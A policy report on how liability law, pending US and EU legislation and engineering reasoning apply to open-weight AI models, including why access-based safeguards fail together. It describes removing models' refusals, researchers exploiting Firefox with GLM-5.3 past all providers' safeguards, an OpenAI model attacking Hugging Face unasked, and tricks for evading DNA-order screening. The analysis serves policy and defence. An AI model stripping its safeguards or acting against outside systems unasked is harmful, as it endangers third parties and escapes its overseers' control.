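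Finally, she has to show a kind of damage that the law compensates. She lost money but suffered no physical injury, and American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers. A patient injured because an attack shut down a hospital would meet this requirement more easily.

If the pensioner had a 50% chance of proving each of the four elements, and the four were independent, she would win about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The developer in the earlier example would then expect to pay about $310,000 of the $5 million, far less than the cost of the precaution.

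### A defendant who is missing, abroad or protected by a licence

Even with a strong claim, the pensioner needs a defendant who can be identified and can pay. The gang is the obvious defendant, but the pensioner may never learn who its members are. The stranger who altered the model may have posted it under a false name.

The developer is easier to find, but it may be in another country. An American court needs authority over a Chinese company before it can hear the case, and a judgment is worth little if the company has no assets within the court's reach. A developer may also be too small to pay.

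Common open-source licences such as MIT disclaim responsibility for damage, but the pensioner never accepted the licence, so the disclaimer shouldn't bind her. It does affect companies that build on the model. Cooley warns that a company running an open-weight model itself may have no promise from the developer to cover claims over harmful or inaccurate output. If its chatbot injures a customer, the company may have to pay compensation that it can't recover from the developer.

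Courts have so far dealt with questions about open-weight models other than liability for misuse. Cooley describes much of the current AI litigation as a dispute over training on copyrighted material. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, for example, an American judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 on its use of 13 authors' books to train its open-weight Llama models. That ruling doesn't help a fraud victim, because it didn't address what strangers did with the weights.

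### Publication as the careless act

A victim has a better case against the developer if she blames its decision to publish the weights, which it made while it still had full control of the model. The developer also can't easily argue that it couldn't have foreseen someone removing the model's refusals, since this is cheap and common.

This argument is stronger for hacking than for fraud. A hospital that could trace an attack to GLM-5.3 could argue that Z.AI knew of the danger, because before publishing the weights the company had seen the model's hacking ability grow faster than expected. Z.AI could cite its two-week delay and extra testing as evidence of care.

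The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. Under the text on congress.wiki, a person claiming a design defect would generally have to prove that, when the developer sold or distributed the product, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks. For a model with public weights, the alternative might be a model trained on filtered data. A victim might also propose access through an API, but the developer would object that this changes how the model is sold, not its design.

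*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. But a developer that tests its model before release by retraining it to be harmful, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, also creates a record of what it knew, which a victim's lawyer could use against it. If courts treat that record mainly as proof of fault, developers will test less. Courts could avoid this by also treating a failure to test as negligent.

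### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so the new one doesn't cover GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 as published. It would cover a new product that a company builds on either model and starts selling in 2027.

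The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied "outside the course of a ...". A university that posts a model for other researchers would probably qualify. A company that gives away weights may not, because the directive treats supply as commercial if the supplier either charges a price or collects personal data for most purposes. The directive has no specific rule for a company that publishes weights for free and earns money from an API for the same model, so courts will have to decide whether the exemption applies.

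Some open-weight models may not count as open source. The directive describes open-source licences as giving anyone the freedom to run, copy and change the software. A licence that forbids certain uses, or requires large companies to pass a security review, as GLM-5.3's does, does not fit that description well.

Companies that build products remain liable even when the model's developer is exempt. Suppose a firm sells a medication app built on a university's open-weight model, and the app tells a customer to take twice the safe dose. She can claim compensation from the firm, which can't contract out of its liability to her. If the model came from a commercial developer and was itself defective, she may be able to claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies would then divide the cost.

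The directive is harder to apply when a stranger has altered the model. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market, which seems to be the case when a stranger removes a model's refusals. The manufacturer loses this defense if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control. Under the directive, control includes consenting to modifications, and an MIT licence lets everyone modify the model. A victim could therefore argue that the developer legally controlled the modification, even though it could not have prevented it in practice. The developer would answer that a general permission to modify isn't consent to a particular harmful change.

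Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. Someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result for free probably isn't acting commercially, so the directive wouldn't apply to them. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a change isn't "substantial" if the manufacturer foresaw it in its initial risk assessment. A developer that had already tested its model without refusals might therefore be unable to pass responsibility to a company that removed them.

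When a developer is outside the EU, victims can seek compensation from the importer or the developer's representative in the EU. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules suit physical goods better than files that users download directly from abroad. Posting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless it is done commercially, which probably protects many sites that distribute weights.

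The directive would not help the pensioner, because it excludes purely financial losses. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property they don't use only for work, and the loss of personal data such as deleted files. Her remaining claims would come from national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

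### The SAFE AI Act and other American proposals

The SAFE AI Act would let the government block releases and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December 2026. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Representative Sara Jacobs emphasised civil penalties, as her office reported in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Penalties usually go to the government, so only the liability clause would clearly help victims.

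The clause fits the Hugging Face break-in well because nobody had asked OpenAI's model to attack an outside company. It fits the pensioner's case less well because the gang intended the fraud. She could argue that the developer didn't intend it, but a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

Other proposals would also widen liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

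The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written two model bills for American states. The stricter one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. Under the bill, harm is catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year.

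These texts give different answers when a stranger has altered the model:

| Text | Who is liable for an altered model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The original manufacturer, unless the defect arose later and outside its control; also anyone who commercially supplies a substantially modified version | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | The original developer if its design was defective; anyone who substantially modifies the system also counts as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee | Senate bill from 2025 |
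| Institute's product liability bill | The original developer, unless the alteration was substantial and unforeseeable, according to the Future of Life Institute | Model bill |
| Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Any developer above the computing threshold that published the weights, for foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years | Model bill |

Under the AI LEAD Act, a company that deploys an AI system can ask the court to be dropped from a case if the developer is available, solvent and subject to the court's authority, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. If the developer is a Chinese company beyond the court's reach, the deployer stays in the case, which gives American businesses a reason to check a foreign model before building on it.

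### The person who does the harm

Fraud is a crime whether the offender writes the messages by hand, uses a hosted model or runs one at home. A victim can also sue the offenders for her money if the police identify them. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change the offenders' liability, though it can leave investigators without a host's account records.

In many countries, someone who sells fraudsters a model with its safeguards removed, knowing what they plan, also commits a crime. Someone who posts the same model for general use is much harder to prosecute, because researchers and novelists also want models that refuse less.

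A company that hosts the model can see requests, so ignoring clear warnings that a customer is defrauding people would look more careless than anything the developer did. The institute's catastrophic harm bill would exempt users, independent hosts, and companies that build on the model from liability under the bill itself, but victims could still sue them under other laws.

### Foreseeable misuse or control

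Supporters of strict liability want developers to pay for harm without victims having to prove carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this would make companies consider how to make their systems safe, not just how to meet regulators' requirements. It rejects the objection that strict liability would discourage innovation, because developers would pay only for the harm they cause.

That reply is less convincing for open weights. A company selling a closed model can cover the cost of harm by raising its prices. A company that publishes weights gives away most of the benefit but would still be liable for the full cost of harm, so it might withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes reduces this problem, though a victim would still have to prove which model caused the harm.

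The opposing view is that each party should be responsible for the decisions it controls. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, holds developers responsible for training, testing and release, distributors for checking files and showing where they came from, product builders for what a system can access, and users for deliberate misuse. On this view, the Drupal project isn't responsible when someone uses its code to run a fraudulent website, but it must handle security flaws in that code properly.

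The essay also points out that many American states hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The comparison can support either side. The bar is responsible because it could see the customer's condition, and an open-weight developer can't see who is using its model. But the developer chose to release the model in a way that prevents it from monitoring users.

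Both sides accept that a developer should answer for its decision to publish, and the essay acknowledges that publication may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. They disagree mainly about how much later misuse should count against the developer. If a gang commits a fraud that it could have committed with any of a dozen models, control is the better guide to responsibility, so the gang should be liable. If a model makes mass-casualty attacks much easier, the developer's decision to publish matters more than any later decision, and foreseeable misuse should count against the developer.

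In American courts, either rule would burden American developers more than Chinese developers with no assets in the United States, though the courts could still enforce judgments against American businesses that build on Chinese models.

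## Why these rules fail together, and by how much

An attacker who downloads a capable model avoids most of the protection from testing, usage policies, monitoring, customer checks and liability at once. Although these look like five separate protections, when one fails to stop such an attacker, most of the others fail too. How much protection remains depends mainly on how many attackers can download a capable model.

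### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components meant to back each other up. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen note that such events can cancel the benefit of spares. They trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

If a power station has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if the pumps are in the same basement, and a tenth of each pump's failures come from floods that stop both, floods alone disable both pumps once in 1,000 times. Separate faults add about 1 in 12,000 (0.009 × 0.009). A double failure is now about eleven times more likely, although each pump is as reliable as before. Engineers call the shared fraction,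 here 10%, the beta factor. Adding a third pump would hardly help unless it were on higher ground.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. If ten independent methods each fail one time in ten, all ten will fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance that all ten fail is still one in ten, and nine of the methods add nothing. Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that are easy to add to today's models shared nearly all their weaknesses because they rely on the same standard way of training a model. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable method can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances.

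The analysis is explicitly exploratory and concerns training methods, not regulation. But access-based rules share a weakness for a similar reason. The company that controls a model is the easiest party for a government to find, so lawmakers keep giving it new duties.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, five independent barriers each stop half of all attempts to misuse a model. The share that gets past all five is (1/2)^5, which is 1/32, or about 3.1%.

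Let q be the share of attempts made by people who can use an open-weight model that is good enough for their purpose. They avoid all five barriers, while everyone else still has to get past them, so the share of attempts that succeeds is q + (1 − q)/32. If q is 20%, then out of 1,000 attempts, 200 succeed with a downloaded model and 25 of the other 800 get past the barriers. The total is 225, or 22.5%, about seven times as many as before.

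| Share of attempts that can use an open model (q) | Five barriers, each stopping 50% | Five barriers, each stopping 90% | Five 50% barriers, plus one outside access that stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% get through | 0.001% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 25.8% |

Part of the rise from 3.1% to 22.5% happens because each barrier is weaker. When q is 20%, a barrier misses those 20% and half of the rest, so it stops only 40% of all attempts. Five independent barriers that each stop 40% would let through 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The rest of the increase, from 7.8% to 22.5%, happens because all five miss the same people. Together they protect only slightly better than two independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts.

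Better access rules can't close this gap. Raising all five access barriers from 50% to 90% effectiveness would reduce the share of attempts that get through only from 22.5% to 20%, and adding a sixth barrier at 50% instead would reduce it only to 21.3%. Adding a barrier that works whichever model the attacker used, and stops half of the attempts that reach it, would reduce it to about 11%. Even if that barrier stopped only one attempt in nine, it would reduce the share as much as raising all five access barriers to 90%.

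The top row of the table supports the opposite priority, which is to keep strict controls on the strongest closed models. When no open-weight model has a dangerous ability, better access rules reduce the share of attempts that get through from 3.1% to almost nothing. But this advantage shrinks quickly as q rises. Once q passes about 3%, more than half of the successful attempts come from people using downloaded models.

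### What the example leaves out

Liability influences what a developer does beforehand, and testing informs its decision to release a model, so neither is a barrier that each attempt has to pass. If a bad test result stops a developer from publishing a model, it keeps q from rising, which would be worth more than any improvement to filters. But this only works if other developers hold back too, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

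The barriers around a hosted model aren't fully independent either. A stolen account can defeat both a customer check and a ban, and an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces may fool both the classifier and the human reviewer. The 3.1% is therefore probably too low. If 10% of attempts on hosted models got through, the total at a q of 20% would be 28%. Open weights would then have multiplied the share of attempts that succeed by about three, rather than seven.

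Two other simplifications make open weights look worse than they are. In the formula, every attempt with a downloaded model gets through, though some would fail because the model made mistakes or a cloud provider closed the account. Everyone who could use an open model also does so in the formula, but the hacking group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used the hosted Claude service, where Anthropic could see its activity. Attackers may use hosted services less often as open models improve.

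Counting attempts instead of damage probably understates the risk of open weights. If people who can run an open model do three times as much damage per attempt as everyone else, then at a q of 20%, about 45% of the potential damage gets through, rather than the 22.5% we get by counting attempts.

### What determines q

The value of q depends on the type of harm. Almost any model can write a convincing fraud letter, so q for fraud is probably close to 100%. For building complete attacks on software, q was probably close to zero in the spring of 2026 and rose when Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August. The lag of a few months between closed and open models determines when q starts to rise, and hardware costs and attackers' skill then determine how fast.

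Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups by skill and resources. The percentages in this table are again invented.

| Group | Share of attempts | Able to use a good enough open model | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Skilled developers, who can modify a model on one machine | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
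| Professional teams, who can retrain a model fully | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Well-resourced groups, comparable to a model developer | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

These figures add up to a q of 14.6%. The best-equipped attackers contribute only one percentage point because there are so few of them. But if one of them published a version of the model without safeguards, and that raised the share of ordinary users with a good enough model from 5% to 25%, q would more than double, to 30.6%.

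An underground host would have a similar effect, but police could lower q again by shutting it down. They can't do that once the model runs on an ordinary computer.

### Whether only the added risk counts

Many defenders of open weights would object that some of these attempts would have succeeded anyway. A fraudster without the newest open model could use an older one, or trick a closed one into helping. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search.

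They propose assessing it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but it does mean they don't provide enough evidence to show that open models had increased the risk.

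They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known evidence of criminals succeeding with open ones. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. An open image model can be adapted to depict a particular person, after which someone with no expertise can use it, and many such models run on a phone or laptop.

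In the worked example, if 12% of attempts already have an adequate open model or other tool before a new model comes out, about 14.8% get through. If the new model raises that share, q, to 20%, then 22.5% get through, an increase of just under eight points. A government should use that increase to decide whether to allow the release, but it should use the full 22.5% to decide how far to rely on access rules, because hospitals and banks face all the attempts that get through.

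Kapoor and colleagues recognize that their framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. The comparison also needs an agreed baseline, which Zhang says is often hard to establish. Zhang's account of OpenAI's tests shows why the baseline matters. In biology, gpt-oss added little compared with rival open-weight models, but the best models, including open ones, were within five points of human experts on a test of practical biology knowledge.

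Later evidence has strengthened the case about images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The finding on hacking holds up less well now. It covered only the search for software flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues said that other kinds of hacking needed separate analysis. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. GLM-5.3 can turn flaws into working attacks almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The older automated tools can't do this as well, so their existence no longer shows that the marginal risk is low.

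How much real attackers have gained is less clear. Public accounts of the South Korean bank breaches don't show whether a closed model would have done as well. Defenders have gained too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned toward thinking that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. It is some evidence about the models already released, but very little about stronger ones. The same applies to two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite, which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those studies date from 2024 or earlier and tested much weaker models.

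The marginal risk of a new open-weight model is probably small for fraud, because older models are already good enough. For hacking, the risk is probably no longer small when the new model is clearly stronger than other open models. For biology, the evidence is too old to settle the question.

### Planning for the assumption to fail

Lawmakers can't measure q precisely, but they can state what they assume about it and decide in advance what would change their minds. RAND, an American research organization, developed a method for this called assumption-based planning. It grew out of work on the US Army's long-range plans, where extrapolating from current trends had proved a poor guide in uncertain times. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Planners list the important assumptions behind a plan, identify those that could fail within the planning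 period, and choose "signposts" that would indicate a failure. They then decide how to keep each assumption true and how to prepare in case it fails.

An assumption is important if the plan would need major changes without it. The Army's plans assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and would have been in serious trouble if they weren't. The plans also assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies, but it could have operated much the same way without them. Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most useful to examine. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

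Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas in the North Atlantic. The plan relied on gas prices holding, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to keep the Soviet share of the market below 35%. Shell's planners worked out what political change might end that agreement and who might lead that change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which was a sign to Shell that the assumption was weakening.

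Access-based rules assume that nearly everyone who wants a model's help with a particular harm has to ask somebody who can refuse. A regulator could watch five signs that this is no longer true:

| Sign | When to review the rule | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model's score on the private test that led a company to restrict a closed model | It reaches three-quarters of the closed model's score | Skilled attackers may no longer need the closed model |
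| Cheapest hardware that can run an open model of that ability | One consumer graphics card is enough | Cloud providers' customer checks no longer reach these users |
| Time until someone publishes a version that doesn't refuse and keeps its abilities | Less than a week | Ordinary users can get the ability without modifying anything |
| Share of investigated attacks using AI in which the model ran privately | One in ten | Attackers are avoiding hosted services |
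| Lag between closed and open models | It is shorter than the time hospitals and utilities take to install fixes | Defenders can't finish repairs before the weights are public |

The exact levels are matters of judgment, and a regulator should set them separately for each kind of harm. Under the first sign, GLM-5.3 would have triggered a review of the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, which it nearly matched in Anthropic's tests. It would have fallen just short of triggering one for the newer Mythos 5, because it reached only about 70% of that model's ExploitBench score.

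Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Download counts are ambiguous because researchers and businesses download models too. Developers can inflate scores on public tests, and one that wants to avoid an export licence might have reason to make its model look weaker. Government testers can avoid both problems by taking the published weights, removing the model's refusals, training it further and running it on private tasks.

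The share of attacks that use privately run models is the closest thing to a direct measure of q, but it is the hardest to collect. In every investigation, police would have to record where the model ran, and they often couldn't find out. A few cases wouldn't be enough to show a trend.

A regulator waiting for an open model to come close would have had almost no warning, because GLM-5.3 came out only weeks after the much weaker Kimi K3. The earliest practical signal is the day a closed model first shows the dangerous ability, since open models have recently followed within months. A government that restricts access to a closed model could therefore set an expected expiry date for the restriction on the same day, and revise it as new open models come out.

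One event can undermine several assumptions at once, as the breakup of the Soviet Union did to those behind the Army's plans. A strong open-weight release would likewise call for a review of usage policies, monitoring and customer checks together, so one office could watch for signs that a review is needed. That office should preferably not be the one that wrote the rules, because the people who wrote them have a motive to believe they still work.

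## Measures that work whoever runs the model

When a company restricts a dangerous closed model, it usually gains a few months before an open-weight model can do the same things. Governments, software makers and likely victims can use those months to make attacks harder to carry out and less damaging, without anyone having to control who can use a model. Some of their measures apply to synthetic DNA orders, software flaws or bank networks, and others apply to what developers do inside their own companies.

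### The argument for adapting

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the best-known case for this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She separates two aims that governments often confuse. One is to track the most advanced systems, which need so much computing power that few developers can build them. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone. The second gets harder every year because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly after somebody first reaches it.

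Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and were partly enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium.

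Toner calls the time between the first model having an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include training the operators of power and water systems, building new defensive software with the best closed models, and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the list only as a sketch.

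She accepts some restrictions but objects to treating them as a permanent solution. Keeping the newest models private for a while lengthens the buffer, as does predicting a dangerous ability before it appears. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They urged governments to reduce the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread.

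Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. She also worried that new techniques might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. Toner wrote that a model needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, but Epoch AI estimates that it takes less time.

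### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The customer sends a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and receives the physical molecule by post. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus without a sample of it would probably need to order pieces of its genetic material this way.

A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with a database of genes from dangerous viruses and bacteria and genes for toxins. If there is a match, an employee checks whether the customer's institution exists, whether it works on that organism, and whether the delivery address belongs to it. The company can then fill the order, ask questions or refuse.

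Tests have exposed weaknesses in both the companies' screening and the software. Rey Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, using simple tricks to disguise the orders, and that 36 had sent them. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening protects much less than the share of companies doing it suggests.

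In a 2025 Microsoft-led study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They used AI design tools to rewrite dangerous proteins so that the sequences looked different but might still work, and many of the rewritten versions got past the screening programs. Once their makers had updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

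Companies already do more screening than the law requires. A 2023 order by President Biden led to American rules requiring institutions that spend federal research money to buy only from companies that screen. In October 2026, those rules would have lowered the shortest sequence that companies must check from 200 letters to 50, making it harder to split an order into harmless-looking pieces. They never covered privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one, so American companies went into 2026 screening mostly by choice. British guidance is voluntary too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a wider biotechnology law.

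Public weights can still weaken DNA order screening indirectly, because the protein models that biologists use are usually open-weight. Screening programs all look for resemblance to known dangers, so a design method that defeats one may defeat several, as the Microsoft study found. Manufacturers can build screening into desktop machines that print DNA, but the owner has physical control of the machine, much as someone with a downloaded model controls its refusals. An attacker who already has a natural sample of a virus may not need to order any DNA.

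### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, is the largest public attempt to use the buffer to repair software. Finding the flaws has gone much faster than fixing them.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger, and 5,276 remained after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the people who maintain the software and was still preparing to report 193. Only 217 were marked as fixed, which is about 4% of the 5,276 entries and 0.6% of all the possible flaws the models had found.

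Anthropic (2026) publishes its own figures for open-source software, and they show where the work piles up.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
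| Flaws that maintainers have fixed | 629 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains why one count gives 217 fixes and the other 629. Anthropic's larger figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while the smaller one includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which KIberblick thinks explains the sharp tone of its analysis. Even by the larger count, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight reported flaws.

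The first delay is in checking, because models produce possible flaws far faster than people can confirm them. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Its six outside firms have checked about a sixth of the findings. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the flaws the firms confirmed, because it lacks the capacity.

The second delay is on the maintainers' side. Many are volunteers with other jobs. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported, early in the project, that serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Since October, Anthropic has offered maintainers a scanner to use on their own projects. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all of them. These maintainers don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers,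 but they have to check the findings themselves.

The maintainer of cURL, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, received 45 of Anthropic's reports. By early November he had examined 34, of which 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. If each report takes three hours to check, checking all 45 takes more than three working weeks, before he repairs anything. In late October the project began accepting reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. That saves the maintainers some work, but it shows attackers those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

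Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help. In KIberblick's AI-assisted search, a person verifies every flaw and attaches a demonstration that the maintainer can reproduce. KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. The sample is small and the figure is self-reported, and KIberblick could not check tens of thousands of findings this way.

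Companies with paid security staff have kept up better. In May Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The shortage is worst in free software that many companies depend on and few pay for. Paying maintainers and people who check reports would therefore probably protect more systems than searching for more flaws.

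VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives some reason to think the danger is smaller than the backlog suggests. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws found by Anthropic, and it knew of attacks using only two of them. But a flaw usually becomes public when a fix is ready, so the low number could also mean that the repairs came in time. It also doesn't cover the thousands of flaws that are still secret and unrepaired. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670. Garrity had warned that this would happen, because the longer a flaw waits, the more likely somebody else, possibly an attacker, is to find it.

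### How a repair can expose the flaw

Security researchers call the delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users the "patch gap". *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used that gap to attack six Firefox releases.

Ament and colleagues gave the model only the information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. Its fastest success took 12 hours. The finished attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Mozilla's published fixes showed the model where to look, but Firefox's other protections still blocked it. The model got past them by also exploiting a second, unpublished flaw. They reported that flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in late October.

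The researchers presented their work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.AI's own. They spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so an attack costs about $1,000 only after someone has built the setup. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after comparable spending. The researchers say a better model or better instructions might succeed, and they make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

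They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, get them to users faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but the fastest attack took only 12 hours. Keeping the code private may not work for long either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from finished Windows programs without seeing their source code.

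Repair can also fail in many products at once when they share a component. Thousands of products can contain the same free library, maintained by two people. If those two are too overwhelmed to fix a flaw, all those products stay open to the same attack.

### Security duties for likely targets

Banks, hospitals and power companies can reduce the damage from an attack by installing updates promptly, separating their networks and practising recovery. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic protections and to use AI in their defences. A government can make such steps compulsory, because a bank can't evade regulation as easily as an anonymous user of a downloaded model can.

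The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 show how much targets may do to defend themselves without being told to. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion in 11 days, a drop of about 3%. Customers may have moved some of that money for other reasons. KB Kookmin Bank plans to raise its security budget from 86.1 billion won to more than 100 billion. Woori Bank already tests its systems with an AI tool that invents attacks and tries them out, and NH NongHyup plans to start using its own in the second half of 2027.

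A hospital has less reason than a bank to spend quickly on security, since patients in an emergency go to the nearest hospital. Patients also bear some of a hospital's losses, and the case for a legal duty is strongest where others bear some of the losses. A bank's security can also affect other banks, because customers who see one break-in may take their money out of several.

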